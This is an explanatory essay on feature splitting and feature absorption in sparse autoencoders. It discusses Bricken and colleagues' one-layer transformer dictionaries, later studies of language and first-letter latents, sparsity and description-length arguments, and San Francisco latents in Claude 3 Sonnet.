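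A cluster on the map could also miss some of a script's latents or include latents from another script. The team explains the clusters by saying that latents with similar decoder vectors promote similar next tokens. If so, the latents for the first and second halves of Arabic characters may lie some distance apart, because they promote different tokens. The first-half latents for Arabic and Hebrew might even be neighbours, since both predict continuation bytes.

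A/0, the smallest dictionary, also contains a French latent, A/0/14, and a German one, A/0/493. As single latents for a language, these would be convenient starting points for a trace, but the team mentions them because other researchers had reported similar French and German detectors. The team expects the Tamil and Chinese pairs to become more complex in larger dictionaries but doesn't follow any of these latents to A/1.

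### Later studies of language latents

Researchers have since found language-specific latents in much larger models, mostly by studying one dictionary at a time. None of the studies below follows a language latent from a small dictionary to a larger one, so the language examples remain untested as cases of splitting.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B using translations of the same sentences into ten languages. They ranked each latent by its average activation in one language minus its average in the others. For most languages, the top latent scored far higher than the rest. The second latent can still matter, since in some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing the top two French latents together harmed the prediction of French text more than the sum of the effects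 of removing each alone. But in six layers, the second French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish. A latent shared by two languages can't simply be a narrower piece of a French latent, which is another reason not to assume that a group of latents within one dictionary split from a single parent.

The number of latents per language also depends on the search method. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for latents in Llama 3.1 8B that fired on each of 100 sentences in a language, and discarded those that fired just as consistently on random tokens. Typically fewer than five remained. Removing the top two from a layer substantially worsened predictions only in the matching language, although for English it had almost no effect.

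The filter would exclude most narrow latents, so this result doesn't rule out further splitting within a language. A latent for French legal prose, for example, would not fire on all 100 French sentences. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) likewise considers only latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language's text. Such methods are useful for finding a parent latent but poorly suited to finding the narrower latents it splits into.

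Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) report in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* that autoencoders can also have separate latents for the same function in different languages, such as a full stop in French and in English. To measure this duplication in Gemma 2 2B, they translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. With a standard autoencoder, the English and German versions shared about 2.5 of the eight latents (a difference of 10.9 out of a possible 16), and the French and Spanish versions shared about 4.4.

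An autoencoder designed to learn general latents with narrower ones beneath them had more overlap for every pair. Some of the separation between languages therefore seems to come from the autoencoder's design rather than from the language model. Muchane and colleagues don't break the language comparison down by dictionary size, so the comparison doesn't show whether a general full-stop latent in a small dictionary is replaced by a separate latent for each language in a larger dictionary.

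*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, measuring how four properties of a text affect which latents are active in Gemma 3 27B. Script had the largest effect, followed by wording, language and meaning. The results were nearly identical for both dictionaries, so the sixteenfold increase in size didn't noticeably change how sensitive the latents as a whole were to script. But this overall result could stay the same even if one Arabic latent split into four, because all four would still become inactive when the script changed.

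*Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of sparse autoencoders, includes a set made for studying feature splitting in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The set's dictionaries double in size at each step, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, with the same sparsity coefficients at each size. To test directly whether the main Arabic latent splits, a researcher could use Deng and colleagues' ranking to find it in the smallest dictionary, record the tokens on which it fires, and see which latents fire on those tokens in each larger dictionary.

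Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) traced other categories in this way in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, and their results suggest what to look for. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In one case, a latent in the smallest dictionary activated on text beginning with "a", including at least 88% of the examples in each of four two-letter groups. In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent still activated on all the "ah" examples but on only 24% of those beginning with "ab", most of which now had their own latent. This gap resembles the failure of A/1/3450 to activate on "al-".

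In still larger dictionaries, a latent for the whole "a" category returned alongside the narrower ones. If Arabic follows the same pattern, a dictionary much larger than A/1 should contain a general Arabic latent that also fires on "al-". Peng and colleagues also found that the temporary loss disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per text as the largest ones. Tracing Arabic through the Gemma Scope dictionaries would therefore require varying sparsity as well as size, because a gap in the main latent might only mean that too few latents could fire at once.

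## Latents for the word "the" in mathematics and physics

Bricken and colleagues followed one family of latents through their three smallest dictionaries, A/0, A/1 and A/2. Three of A/0's 512 latents fire on words in different technical settings. The team linked these to narrower latents in A/1 and A/2 using masked cosine similarity, which compares two latents only on tokens where one of them fires.

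One latent in A/0, A/0/341, fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose. Bricken and colleagues call this a token-in-context latent, because it responds to a particular token in a particular kind of text. (Another in the same dictionary, A/0/20, fires on the character "<" in HTML.) The narrower versions in A/2 differ from A/0/341 in the words they promote as well as in where they fire:

| Latent | Dictionary size | Setting | Words promoted after "the" |
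|---|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | 512 | mathematical prose | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | 16,384 | machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | 16,384 | abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| A/2/2609 | 16,384 | gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

These words come from the top of each latent's list of logit weights, so they indicate what each latent predicts but not how much it helps the transformer.

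The label "the" is a little too narrow for A/0/341, which also fires on words such as "special" and "this". A noun phrase often follows each of these words, so the latent may be better described as predicting a mathematical noun phrase. That would explain why the larger dictionaries separate "the" from "a" as well as one subject from another, since slightly different noun phrases follow the two articles.

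Latents in one dictionary can split into several in the next, but they can also merge, so a narrow latent can have more than one parent and the links between dictionaries don't form a tree. Merging makes sense if we picture a table with tokens as rows and subjects as columns. If A/1 had one latent for "the" in all mathematics and another for both articles in topology, a latent in A/2 for "the" in topology would fire only where both of those fire, and masked cosine similarity would link it to both. Bricken and colleagues likewise suggest treating token-in-context latents as a two-dimensional family, with one dimension for the token and one for the context.

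Larger dictionaries have more latents for "the". A/4, the second-largest dictionary in the series, has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. The team also found similar families for "a", "of" and full stops, and had not expected any of them.

### Local and compositional codes

It seems reasonable for a model to represent the German article "die" separately from the English verb, but it is less obvious why it would need a hundred versions of "the". Bricken and colleagues consider two explanations. The transformer might use what they call a local code, with a separate direction for each pair of token and context. Or it might use a compositional code, with one direction for "the" and another for physics, and the autoencoder might combine them into one latent.

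*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains the two codes with coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 units, one for each combination. A compositional code needs only eight, and two of them fire for each object.

The local code needs more units but lets the next layer compute more functions. Olah's example is a neuron that should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. With a local code, the neuron can have positive weights on the units for black circles and white triangles. No choice of weights works with a compositional code. The weights for "black" and "circle" would have to add up to more than the neuron's threshold, and so would those for "white" and "triangle", so all four together would exceed twice the threshold. But the two unwanted combinations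 use the same four weights, and neither may exceed the threshold, so the four together can be at most twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

Olah points out that training a linear classifier to detect "the" or physics can't show which code a model uses. A linear classifier can detect "red" in a local code by adding up all the units for red objects, even though no unit represents red on its own.

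### The argument from sharper predictions

Bricken and colleagues think the transformer uses a local code to some extent. They argue that with separate units for "the" and physics, the model would have to add two effects, one favouring words that follow "the" and one favouring words common in physics. A dedicated unit for "the" in physics could allow a sharper prediction.

Here is an invented example. Suppose these are the ideal scores for "Lagrangian" as the next word:

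| | After "the" | After another word |
|---|---|---|
| Physics text | 5 | 1 |
| Other text | 0 | 0 |

The word "the" should add 4 to the score for "Lagrangian" in physics text and nothing in other text. A model that can only add a fixed effect for "the" to a fixed effect for physics can't do both. The least-squares compromise, with all four cases weighted equally, gives 4 and 2 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. The score for "Lagrangian" is then 1 too low after "the" in physics text and 1 too high after "the" in a cookery book. An error of 1 changes a word's odds by a factor of about 2.7.

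I think this is a good argument that the model would benefit from something specific to the pair, but that doesn't require a purely local code.

A model could have one unit for "the", one for physics and a third that adds the missing 4 when the first two are active together. This mixed code would give the same predictions and still represent "the" and physics separately.

Two other considerations favour pair-specific units. Bricken and colleagues note that MLP layers are well suited to detecting conjunctions of tokens, and the dictionaries describe an MLP layer. Olah adds that a network can hold far more features in superposition if they don't combine freely. "The" in physics and "the" in cookery never occur at the same token, so they would take little capacity to store this way.

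### Why the penalty rewards fused latents

The main objection is that an autoencoder would tend to produce such latents even if the model had no corresponding features. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility, since a local code is sparser and the L1 penalty may favour sparsity too strongly. In 2024, Demian Till developed it into a general argument, which Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) summarise and test in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Till argued that when two common features often occur together, the autoencoder can lower its penalty by giving the combination its own composite latent.

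Suppose the model represents "the" as the vector (1, 0) and physics as (0, 1), so that "the" in a physics text gives (1, 1). With a latent for each feature, both fire at 1. With a single latent whose decoder vector has length 1 and points along the diagonal, that latent fires at the length of (1, 1). The L1 costs are

$$1 + 1 = 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

Both versions reconstruct the vector exactly, but the composite's L1 penalty is lower by 0.59 times the L1 coefficient $\lambda$. With three features at right angles, the penalty is $3\lambda$ for separate latents and $1.73\lambda$ for the composite.

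The encoder can implement this too. For an input $(x, y)$, a composite latent with activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt{2}(x + y - 1))$ fires at 1.41 on (1, 1) and stays off when only one feature is present. A latent with activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$ fires on "the" outside physics. The dictionary now has one latent for "the" in physics and another for "the" elsewhere, even though the model has not changed.

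More generally, if the decoder vectors have length 1, the sum of the activations is at least the length of the vector they reconstruct. A latent pointing in the same direction as an activation vector therefore reconstructs it with the lowest possible penalty. Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, as a result, the optimum for a sufficiently wide dictionary gives each direction in the data its own latent.

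A smaller dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature and combination. Suppose $\lambda = 0.2$ and there is room for one more latent, which could represent either the combination above or a rarer third feature of length 1. After accounting for how the penalty shrinks activations, a latent for the combination lowers the loss by about 0.11 per occurrence, compared with 0.81 for the third feature. The combination is therefore the better choice only if it is more than about 7.6 times as common as the third feature. Till expected this kind of competition to leave some rare features without a latent.

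This would account for much of what Bricken and colleagues found. Small dictionaries would have few composites because other latents are more useful, while larger ones would have many, such as "the" in algebra and "the" in field theory. Two composites that share "the" but have unrelated subjects would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so they would also cluster on the map of decoder vectors.

We'd expect the different next words in the first table whether or not the objection is right. Logit weights follow almost linearly from decoder vectors, so a composite of "the" and algebra would also promote words that suit both, such as "subgroup".

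### Do trained autoencoders fuse features?

Anders and colleagues tested Till's argument on a small artificial model with four known features in two pairs. When every example contained one feature from each pair, autoencoders trained on the model's activations mostly learned the combinations, across a range of learning rates and L1 coefficients. When 75% of the examples contained only one feature, the autoencoders found the original features more often, but still not reliably.

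Commenters on the post objected that little in the data favored the original features over their combinations. In the first version of the experiment, all the activations lay on the diagonals, so the combinations were arguably the natural features of the data. Anders agreed. The team had also tried Till's proposed remedy, a penalty on decoder vectors that point in similar directions, but it didn't help because the four combinations were just as far apart as the four original features.

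Richer data also creates pressure against fusion. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person needs another word that cancels the sidewalk, so they could just as well have started with "tree" and "sidewalk". Their theory predicts that dictionaries recover common underlying features first and keep them as dictionary size increases. In their experiments, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents had matches in every larger size they trained.

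This result offers limited reassurance about the "the" family. The theory limits how many latents can fire at once but doesn't penalize their activations, so it doesn't account for the drop from 2 to 1.41. It also can't separate features that always occur together. The experiments used embedding models, which have no separate activation for each "the".

Dorrell analyses the L1 objective and finds that a dictionary with one latent per feature is stable when the features are sparse and independent. But in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another is active, so the dictionary can't contain both a latent for every "the" and a latent for "the" in physics. The lack of a general "the" latent in a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has a general "the" feature.

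Trained autoencoders may not reach these optima. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on synthetic data with nested features. With two such features, the exact optimum is known to merge them. None of the autoencoders merged the features or recovered the full set. Most latents did not align closely with any true feature, with median best cosine similarities of 0.5 to 0.7. The arithmetic therefore establishes an incentive to merge features, but researchers still have to check whether a particular latent is a composite. Later researchers did this by decomposing latents with a second autoencoder, an idea that *MetaSAEs* (2026) builds into training.

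### Counting bits instead of active latents

If sparsity always favours composites, perhaps dictionaries need a different criterion. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, they prefer the one whose activations take the fewest bits to transmit. Extra latents then add to the description length, because the message must also specify which ones are active.

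They consider two features, A and B, that are either on or off. If A is on with probability $p_A$, its latent costs on average

$$H(p_A) = -p_A \log_2 p_A - (1 - p_A)\log_2(1 - p_A)$$

bits per token. A dictionary with separate latents for A and B costs $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$. The alternative has three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both. If both are on with probability $p_{AB}$, it costs

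$$H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$$

The third latent always reduces the average number of active latents, by exactly $p_{AB}$. It reduces the description length only if A and B occur together often enough. Some invented frequencies show the difference:

| How often A, B and both occur | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents | Accept the third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 1% | 0.938 | 0.954 | no |
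| 10%, 10%, 8% | 0.938 | 0.685 | yes |
| 3%, 1%, 0.03% | 0.2752 | 0.2756 | no |

In the first row, the features occur together only as often as chance predicts. If A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, the third latent starts to meet the criterion when they occur together on about 2.5% of tokens.

The last row is a rough model of "the" and physics, if "the" makes up 3% of all text and is equally common in physics. By the criterion, adding a separate latent for "the" in physics is worse by a tiny margin, while a sparsity penalty would favour it. This assumes that the effects of "the" and physics simply add. If the combination has an additional effect, as the argument from sharper predictions suggests, two latents reconstruct the activations less accurately, and the comparison no longer holds error equal.

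Minimizing description length also rules out the most extreme splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that a typical dictionary for GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 latents active, needs about 1,405 bits per token. A dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token sequence would need about 2,000 by the same formula. The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies two terms that the formula adds. On images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used latents for pen strokes, whereas sparser dictionaries had latents resembling whole digits.

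But the shortest description need not match the features the model uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical model whose activations represent a red or blue square or circle, and whose later layers use colour and shape separately. Four latents for the combinations are sparser than four for the individual properties, because one fires at a time instead of two. If all four objects are equally common, the combinations also have a shorter description, at 3.25 bits by the formula above, compared with 4 bits for the separate properties. The criterion would therefore select the combinations, even though the model uses colour and shape separately.

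Before the 2023 study, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* described a related measure, which chooses a dictionary by the total information needed to represent both its activations and its decoder vectors. This gave the correct number of features on synthetic data. On the one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues found that it generally didn't track how interpretable or sparse the latents were, and they stopped relying on it.

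### Measuring whether the effects add

The different next-word predictions are good evidence that the transformer treats "the" differently in algebra and in field theory, because the autoencoder learned its latents without seeing those predictions. But they don't show whether the transformer has a separate unit for each pairing of "the" with a subject or combines a general representation of "the" with one of the subject.

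A more direct test would skip the dictionary and compare average MLP activations $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ in four situations:

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{the, physics}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{the, other}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{we, physics}} + \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{we, other}}$$

Here "we" is a placeholder for any comparison word, and "other" means text on other subjects. If the effects of "the" and physics simply add, $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is close to zero, and a latent for the pair is a composite made by the autoencoder. If $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is large and raises the score of words like "Lagrangian", the transformer has computed something specific to "the" in physics, perhaps alongside separate units for "the" and for physics. In a one-layer model, the path from these activations to the next-word scores is nearly linear, so the same calculation would also measure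 how much sharper the predictions become. In a deeper model, one would also have to examine how later layers use the activations, as in the colour and shape example.

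## Latents that fire on a single token

The technical-writing latents in A/0, the smallest dictionary, each depend on a particular kind of text, but many other latents seemed not to depend on context at all. Bricken and colleagues found a large number of strong latents that each fire on one token, apparently on every instance of it. Their example is " P", a space followed by a capital P, which appears when the tokenizer splits a word like "Pattern" into " P" and "attern". They list these latents, like the three for base64, among the results that first looked like bugs.

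### Why these latents looked wrong

A one-layer transformer can make predictions from the current token alone without using its MLP layer, because the token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the input) also travels along the residual stream straight to the output. This direct path can give each token its own fixed scores for what comes next, which amounts to a table of bigram statistics (how often one token follows another). Suppose the direct path gives "attern" a score of 2 after " P", and a latent that fires equally on every " P" adds 1. A direct path that gave a score of 3 would produce the same prediction, so it isn't obvious why training would use MLP neurons for this.

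Bricken and colleagues think the transformer's MLP layer has many features that fire on " P" in different contexts, rather than one general " P" feature, and that a small dictionary covers them all with one latent. The likely ending after " P" might be "attern" in a software manual and something else in a hospital record. A bigram table can't make that distinction because it has only one row for " P", so it is reasonable for an MLP layer to make it. In larger dictionaries, the team found narrower " P" latents that fire in different contexts and have different effects on the next-token scores.

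They found the narrower latents by reading examples rather than by using the similarity measure they used for technical writing. They don't report how much of the coarse latent's activity the narrower ones cover, or how many other single-token latents split the same way. The objection raised for "the" also applies to the " P" family, because a latent for " P" in software could be a composite of a " P" feature and a software feature.

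### Single-token latents in untrained models

The team's control with shuffled weights suggests that single-token latents can arise without learned structure. Shuffling keeps the overall distribution of weights in each matrix but destroys what the model has learned. The resulting dictionary still had many single-token latents, including ones for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. The team couldn't find sensible interpretations for the other latents in this dictionary, and concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

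The shuffled model has learned no context-specific features that a coarse latent could merge. But a token enters the network as the same vector every time, and even random weights turn it into broadly similar activations, so one latent for a common token can reconstruct many of them. A latent that fires on every " P" is therefore weak evidence that the transformer has learned anything about " P". The different effects of the narrower latents on predictions are better evidence, as they were for the base64 digits.

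Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran similar controls on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each latent and measured how well the description identified the tokens on which the latent fires. In the larger models, the scores for the random and trained versions were often close. In the smallest, the random version scored lower, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, the scores fell to about chance. The readable latents in random models therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector.

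They also measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on " P" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Latents from random models tended to have low entropy at every depth. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features.

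Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, trace single-token latents to an imbalance in the training data. Common tokens occur so often that an autoencoder lowers its average error most by reconstructing them well. In a widely used set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, they estimate that 35% to 45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Their remedy is to add a table with one learned vector $\mathbf{w}_t$ for each token $t$:

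$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d + \mathbf{w}_t$$

The table supplies the part of the reconstruction that is typical of the token, so the latents only have to account for what the context adds. With the table, fewer than 5% of latents fired on any single token presented alone, and the autoencoders needed about 25% fewer active latents for the same reconstruction quality. The table's role in reconstruction resembles the direct path's role in prediction in the argument about bigrams.

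Dooms and Wilhelm also report a trend with dictionary size that seems to contradict the 2023 account. They presented GPT-2 with each token on its own and counted how many tokens strongly activated each latent. The smallest dictionaries had no room for latents specific to one or a few tokens, while the largest had many. In the 2023 study, single-token latents appeared in small dictionaries and were replaced by narrower ones as dictionaries grew. The two findings may be compatible. Because each token was presented without context, the test can show that latents respond to fewer tokens as dictionaries grow, but not whether they also respond in fewer contexts.

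### Testing latents for first letters

The closest later test of the " P" explanation involves a broader property, the first letter of a token. In *A is for Absorption*, David Chanin and colleagues looked for latents that fire on all tokens starting with a given letter, such as "snake" and "short" for S. Nobody has a list of correct labels for " P" in software manuals, but spelling provides one for the first letter of every token in the vocabulary, so the researchers could count exactly where a latent failed to fire.

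They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B. Each prompt gives a few words with their first letters and ends with a new word, such as "dog", for which the model should answer "D". They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) for each letter on the residual stream activations at the new word, using 80% of the tokens, and tested the probes on the rest. They then searched every Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionary with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the latent that best matched each probe. These dictionaries cover all the model's layers and a wide range of sparsities.

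None of the dictionaries did as well as the probes. In the sparsest ones, letter latents rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many tokens with the right one. In the least sparse, they fired on more of the right tokens but also on many wrong ones.

In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S (F1 score 0.81), but not on "short". The probe still detects the S in "short", and Gemma can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 would have.

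To check whether Gemma uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured the score for "S" minus the average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085's decoder vector and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. So on this token, Gemma's information about the first letter passes through a latent that appears to be about the word "short".

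The team calls this feature absorption, because the narrow latent has absorbed part of the general one. They contrast it with the clean split between capital "L" and lower-case "l", where a simple rule determines which latent fires and the two latents together recover the letter. With absorption, the general latent fires on tokens that start with S, except for "short", and nothing about the letter explains the exception. Someone who read only the examples that activate latent 6510 most strongly would have no reason to suspect that it misses "short".

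### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first identify the main latents for a letter, including both halves of any clean split. They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest causal effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. For example, if the probe classifies 1,000 tokens correctly, none of the main latents fires on 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 meet both conditions, the rate is 6%.

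Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, though they compared only two widths. The paper shows the rates in plots. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average absorption rate of 19% in dictionaries of 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

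The original measure undercounts absorption because it misses cases in which the general latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has moved the letter information from the word to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the word has little effect.

### Why sparsity produces absorption

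Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "short" as (0, 1). The word "snake" then gives (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1), because it also starts with S. Both of these dictionaries reconstruct the two words exactly:

| | Active on "snake" | Active on "short" | L1 cost of "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean latents | S latent at 1 | S latent at 1, "short" latent at 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | S latent at 1 | "short" latent at 1.41 | 1.41 |

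With absorption, the decoder vector of the "short" latent points along the diagonal, and the S latent has encoder weights (1, −1), which keep it off when "short" is present. The saving is the same as for a composite of "the" and physics. That composite needed an extra latent because "the" and physics also occur separately, but "short" always starts with S, so two latents are enough and the dictionary doesn't have to grow.

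Training can also reach this state gradually. If the "short" latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the S direction, and decoder vectors have length 1, the L1 cost of "short" is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This falls from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, and every small increase in $\delta$ lowers it. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result without fixing the lengths of the decoder vectors. Using a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a set number of the strongest latents, doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, because absorption represents "short" with one latent and leaves room for another.

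Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a narrow feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the narrow one. Absorption was partial in two other cases. If the general feature varied in strength, its latent typically fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength. If the narrow feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67.

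The optimality result from Dorrell that ruled out a general "the" latent beside one for "the" in physics also rules out separate latents for S and "short". *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of this kind can produce absorption at partial minima of the training loss, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. An autoencoder could therefore settle there even if a better solution exists. These results concern minima of the loss, and trained autoencoders may end up elsewhere, as Plascencia found with nested features.

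*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for something different, in which narrow features collapse into the direction they share. Its formula is still useful for the " P" puzzle. Suppose $k$ narrow features are active at once, and each differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$. The shared direction alone becomes the cheaper code when the sparsity coefficient exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

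One way to get this result is to compare one active latent with an error of $k\alpha^2$ to $k$ active latents with no error. The losses are $k\alpha^2 + \lambda$ and $k\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda_c$. For " P", only one context applies at a time, so $k$ is 1 and $\lambda_c$ is infinite. By this reasoning, the sparsity penalty would never produce a merged " P" latent, and only a shortage of latents would. That fits Bricken and colleagues' explanation.

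### Attempts to reduce absorption

Jin and colleagues argue that the usual penalties encourage absorption because they apply to each token separately. Their alternative applies to a whole batch of tokens. It measures each latent's size as the square root of its summed squared activations across the batch and adds up these sizes for pairs of latents with similar decoder vectors.

In an example batch where 25 tokens start with S and 5 of those are "short", the usual L1 penalty is 30 with clean latents and 27.1 after absorption, so it favours absorption. Adding the L2 norms of the two latents' activations over the batch instead gives $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} = 7.24$ with clean latents and $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} = 7.63$ after absorption, which favours clean latents. The method then multiplies this sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors, which is 0 for the clean pair and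 0.5 for the absorbed pair, so it penalises only absorption.

Jin and colleagues compared their method with three others on Gemma 2 2B, averaging results over five training runs. The last column shows how closely the model's predictions on reconstructed activations match its original predictions, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training method | Absorption rate | Prediction match |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (Batch TopK) | 19.1% | 0.9621 |
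| Penalty on similar decoder vectors (OrtSAE) | 8.2% | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 6.6% | 0.9628 |
| Nested dictionaries (Matryoshka) | 3.6% | 0.9597 |

Nested dictionaries had the least absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. C²R removed about two thirds of the absorption without making reconstruction worse. Its theoretical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88% of the absorbed pairs the team checked, and they warn that the method may suppress distinct features whose decoder vectors are moderately similar. This could affect the context-specific " P" latents, since they probably share much of their direction. A method that discourages absorption might therefore also undo some of the splitting that Bricken and colleagues considered informative.

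*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the text during training, which consistently reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

### Consequences for the early explanation

Bricken and colleagues expected a larger dictionary to replace a coarse latent with more specific ones that together fire on about the same inputs. Letter latents do become narrower, as Peng and colleagues found for text beginning with "a". But a general latent can also remain and fail to fire on some tokens that fit its label, and the latents that fire on those tokens instead may be hard to find by their own labels. For example, a search for "starts with S" would find latent 6510 but probably miss latent 1085.

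This makes general latents less reliable as detectors and may also make them less useful for changing a model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues tried to change Gemma's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for a different one. This worked better with dictionaries of 16,000 latents than with those of 65,000.

The complete "a" latent returned in the largest dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained, so larger dictionaries may not always make the problem worse. But Chanin and colleagues concluded that adjusting size and sparsity was not enough to eliminate absorption.

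Two gaps in the 2023 dictionaries look similar. The main base64 latent in A/1 doesn't fire on lone digits, and the main Arabic latent didn't fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", but another latent did. The base64 gap is closer to the clean split between "L" and "l", because the division between letters and digits is easy to state. The Arabic gap is more like "short", a specific exception to a general rule. Showing that it is absorption would require finding a general Arabic direction in the decoder vector of the "al-" latent, then showing that removing this component makes the transformer worse at predicting the Arabic text that follows.

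## San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet

In the one-layer transformer, latents mostly respond to scripts, strings and single words. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model, Templeton and colleagues found latents for people, places and abstract ideas, many of which fire on the same subject in several languages and in images. They give numbers for only one case of feature splitting, in which a "San Francisco" latent in the 1M dictionary (about one million latents) corresponds to two latents in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary.

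*Scaling Monosemanticity* found a family of San Francisco latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, 34M/31164353, by comparing decoder vectors from all three dictionaries. The latents closest to the bridge latent are for particular places in the city, such as the island of Alcatraz and the Presidio, a large park. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County are less similar to it, and latents for distant tourist attractions, such as the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are less similar still.

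### Evidence for the family

The evidence that eleven latents replaced one is that their decoder vectors are similar and their subjects are related. Templeton and colleagues don't report how much of the text that activates the San Francisco latent also activates the eleven, or how Claude's output changes when the eleven are turned off together. They also don't report how typical this pattern is. They describe two other neighbourhoods, around latents for immunology and inner conflict, but don't count the splits in either.

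As with the Arabic latents, similar decoder vectors don't show that a parent and its children fire on the same text. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations exactly. If one latent fired on San Francisco only in travel guides and another only in court records, they could have identical decoder vectors and never fire together.

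Comparing activations would give better evidence, but ordinary cosine similarity gives narrow children low scores, as it did for the rare child in the earlier example. In the idealised split described for base64, eleven equal children would each score only 0.30 against their parent, so low scores for the eleven San Francisco latents wouldn't be evidence against a split. A fair test would check whether all eleven combined fire on the parent's tokens at about the parent's strength.

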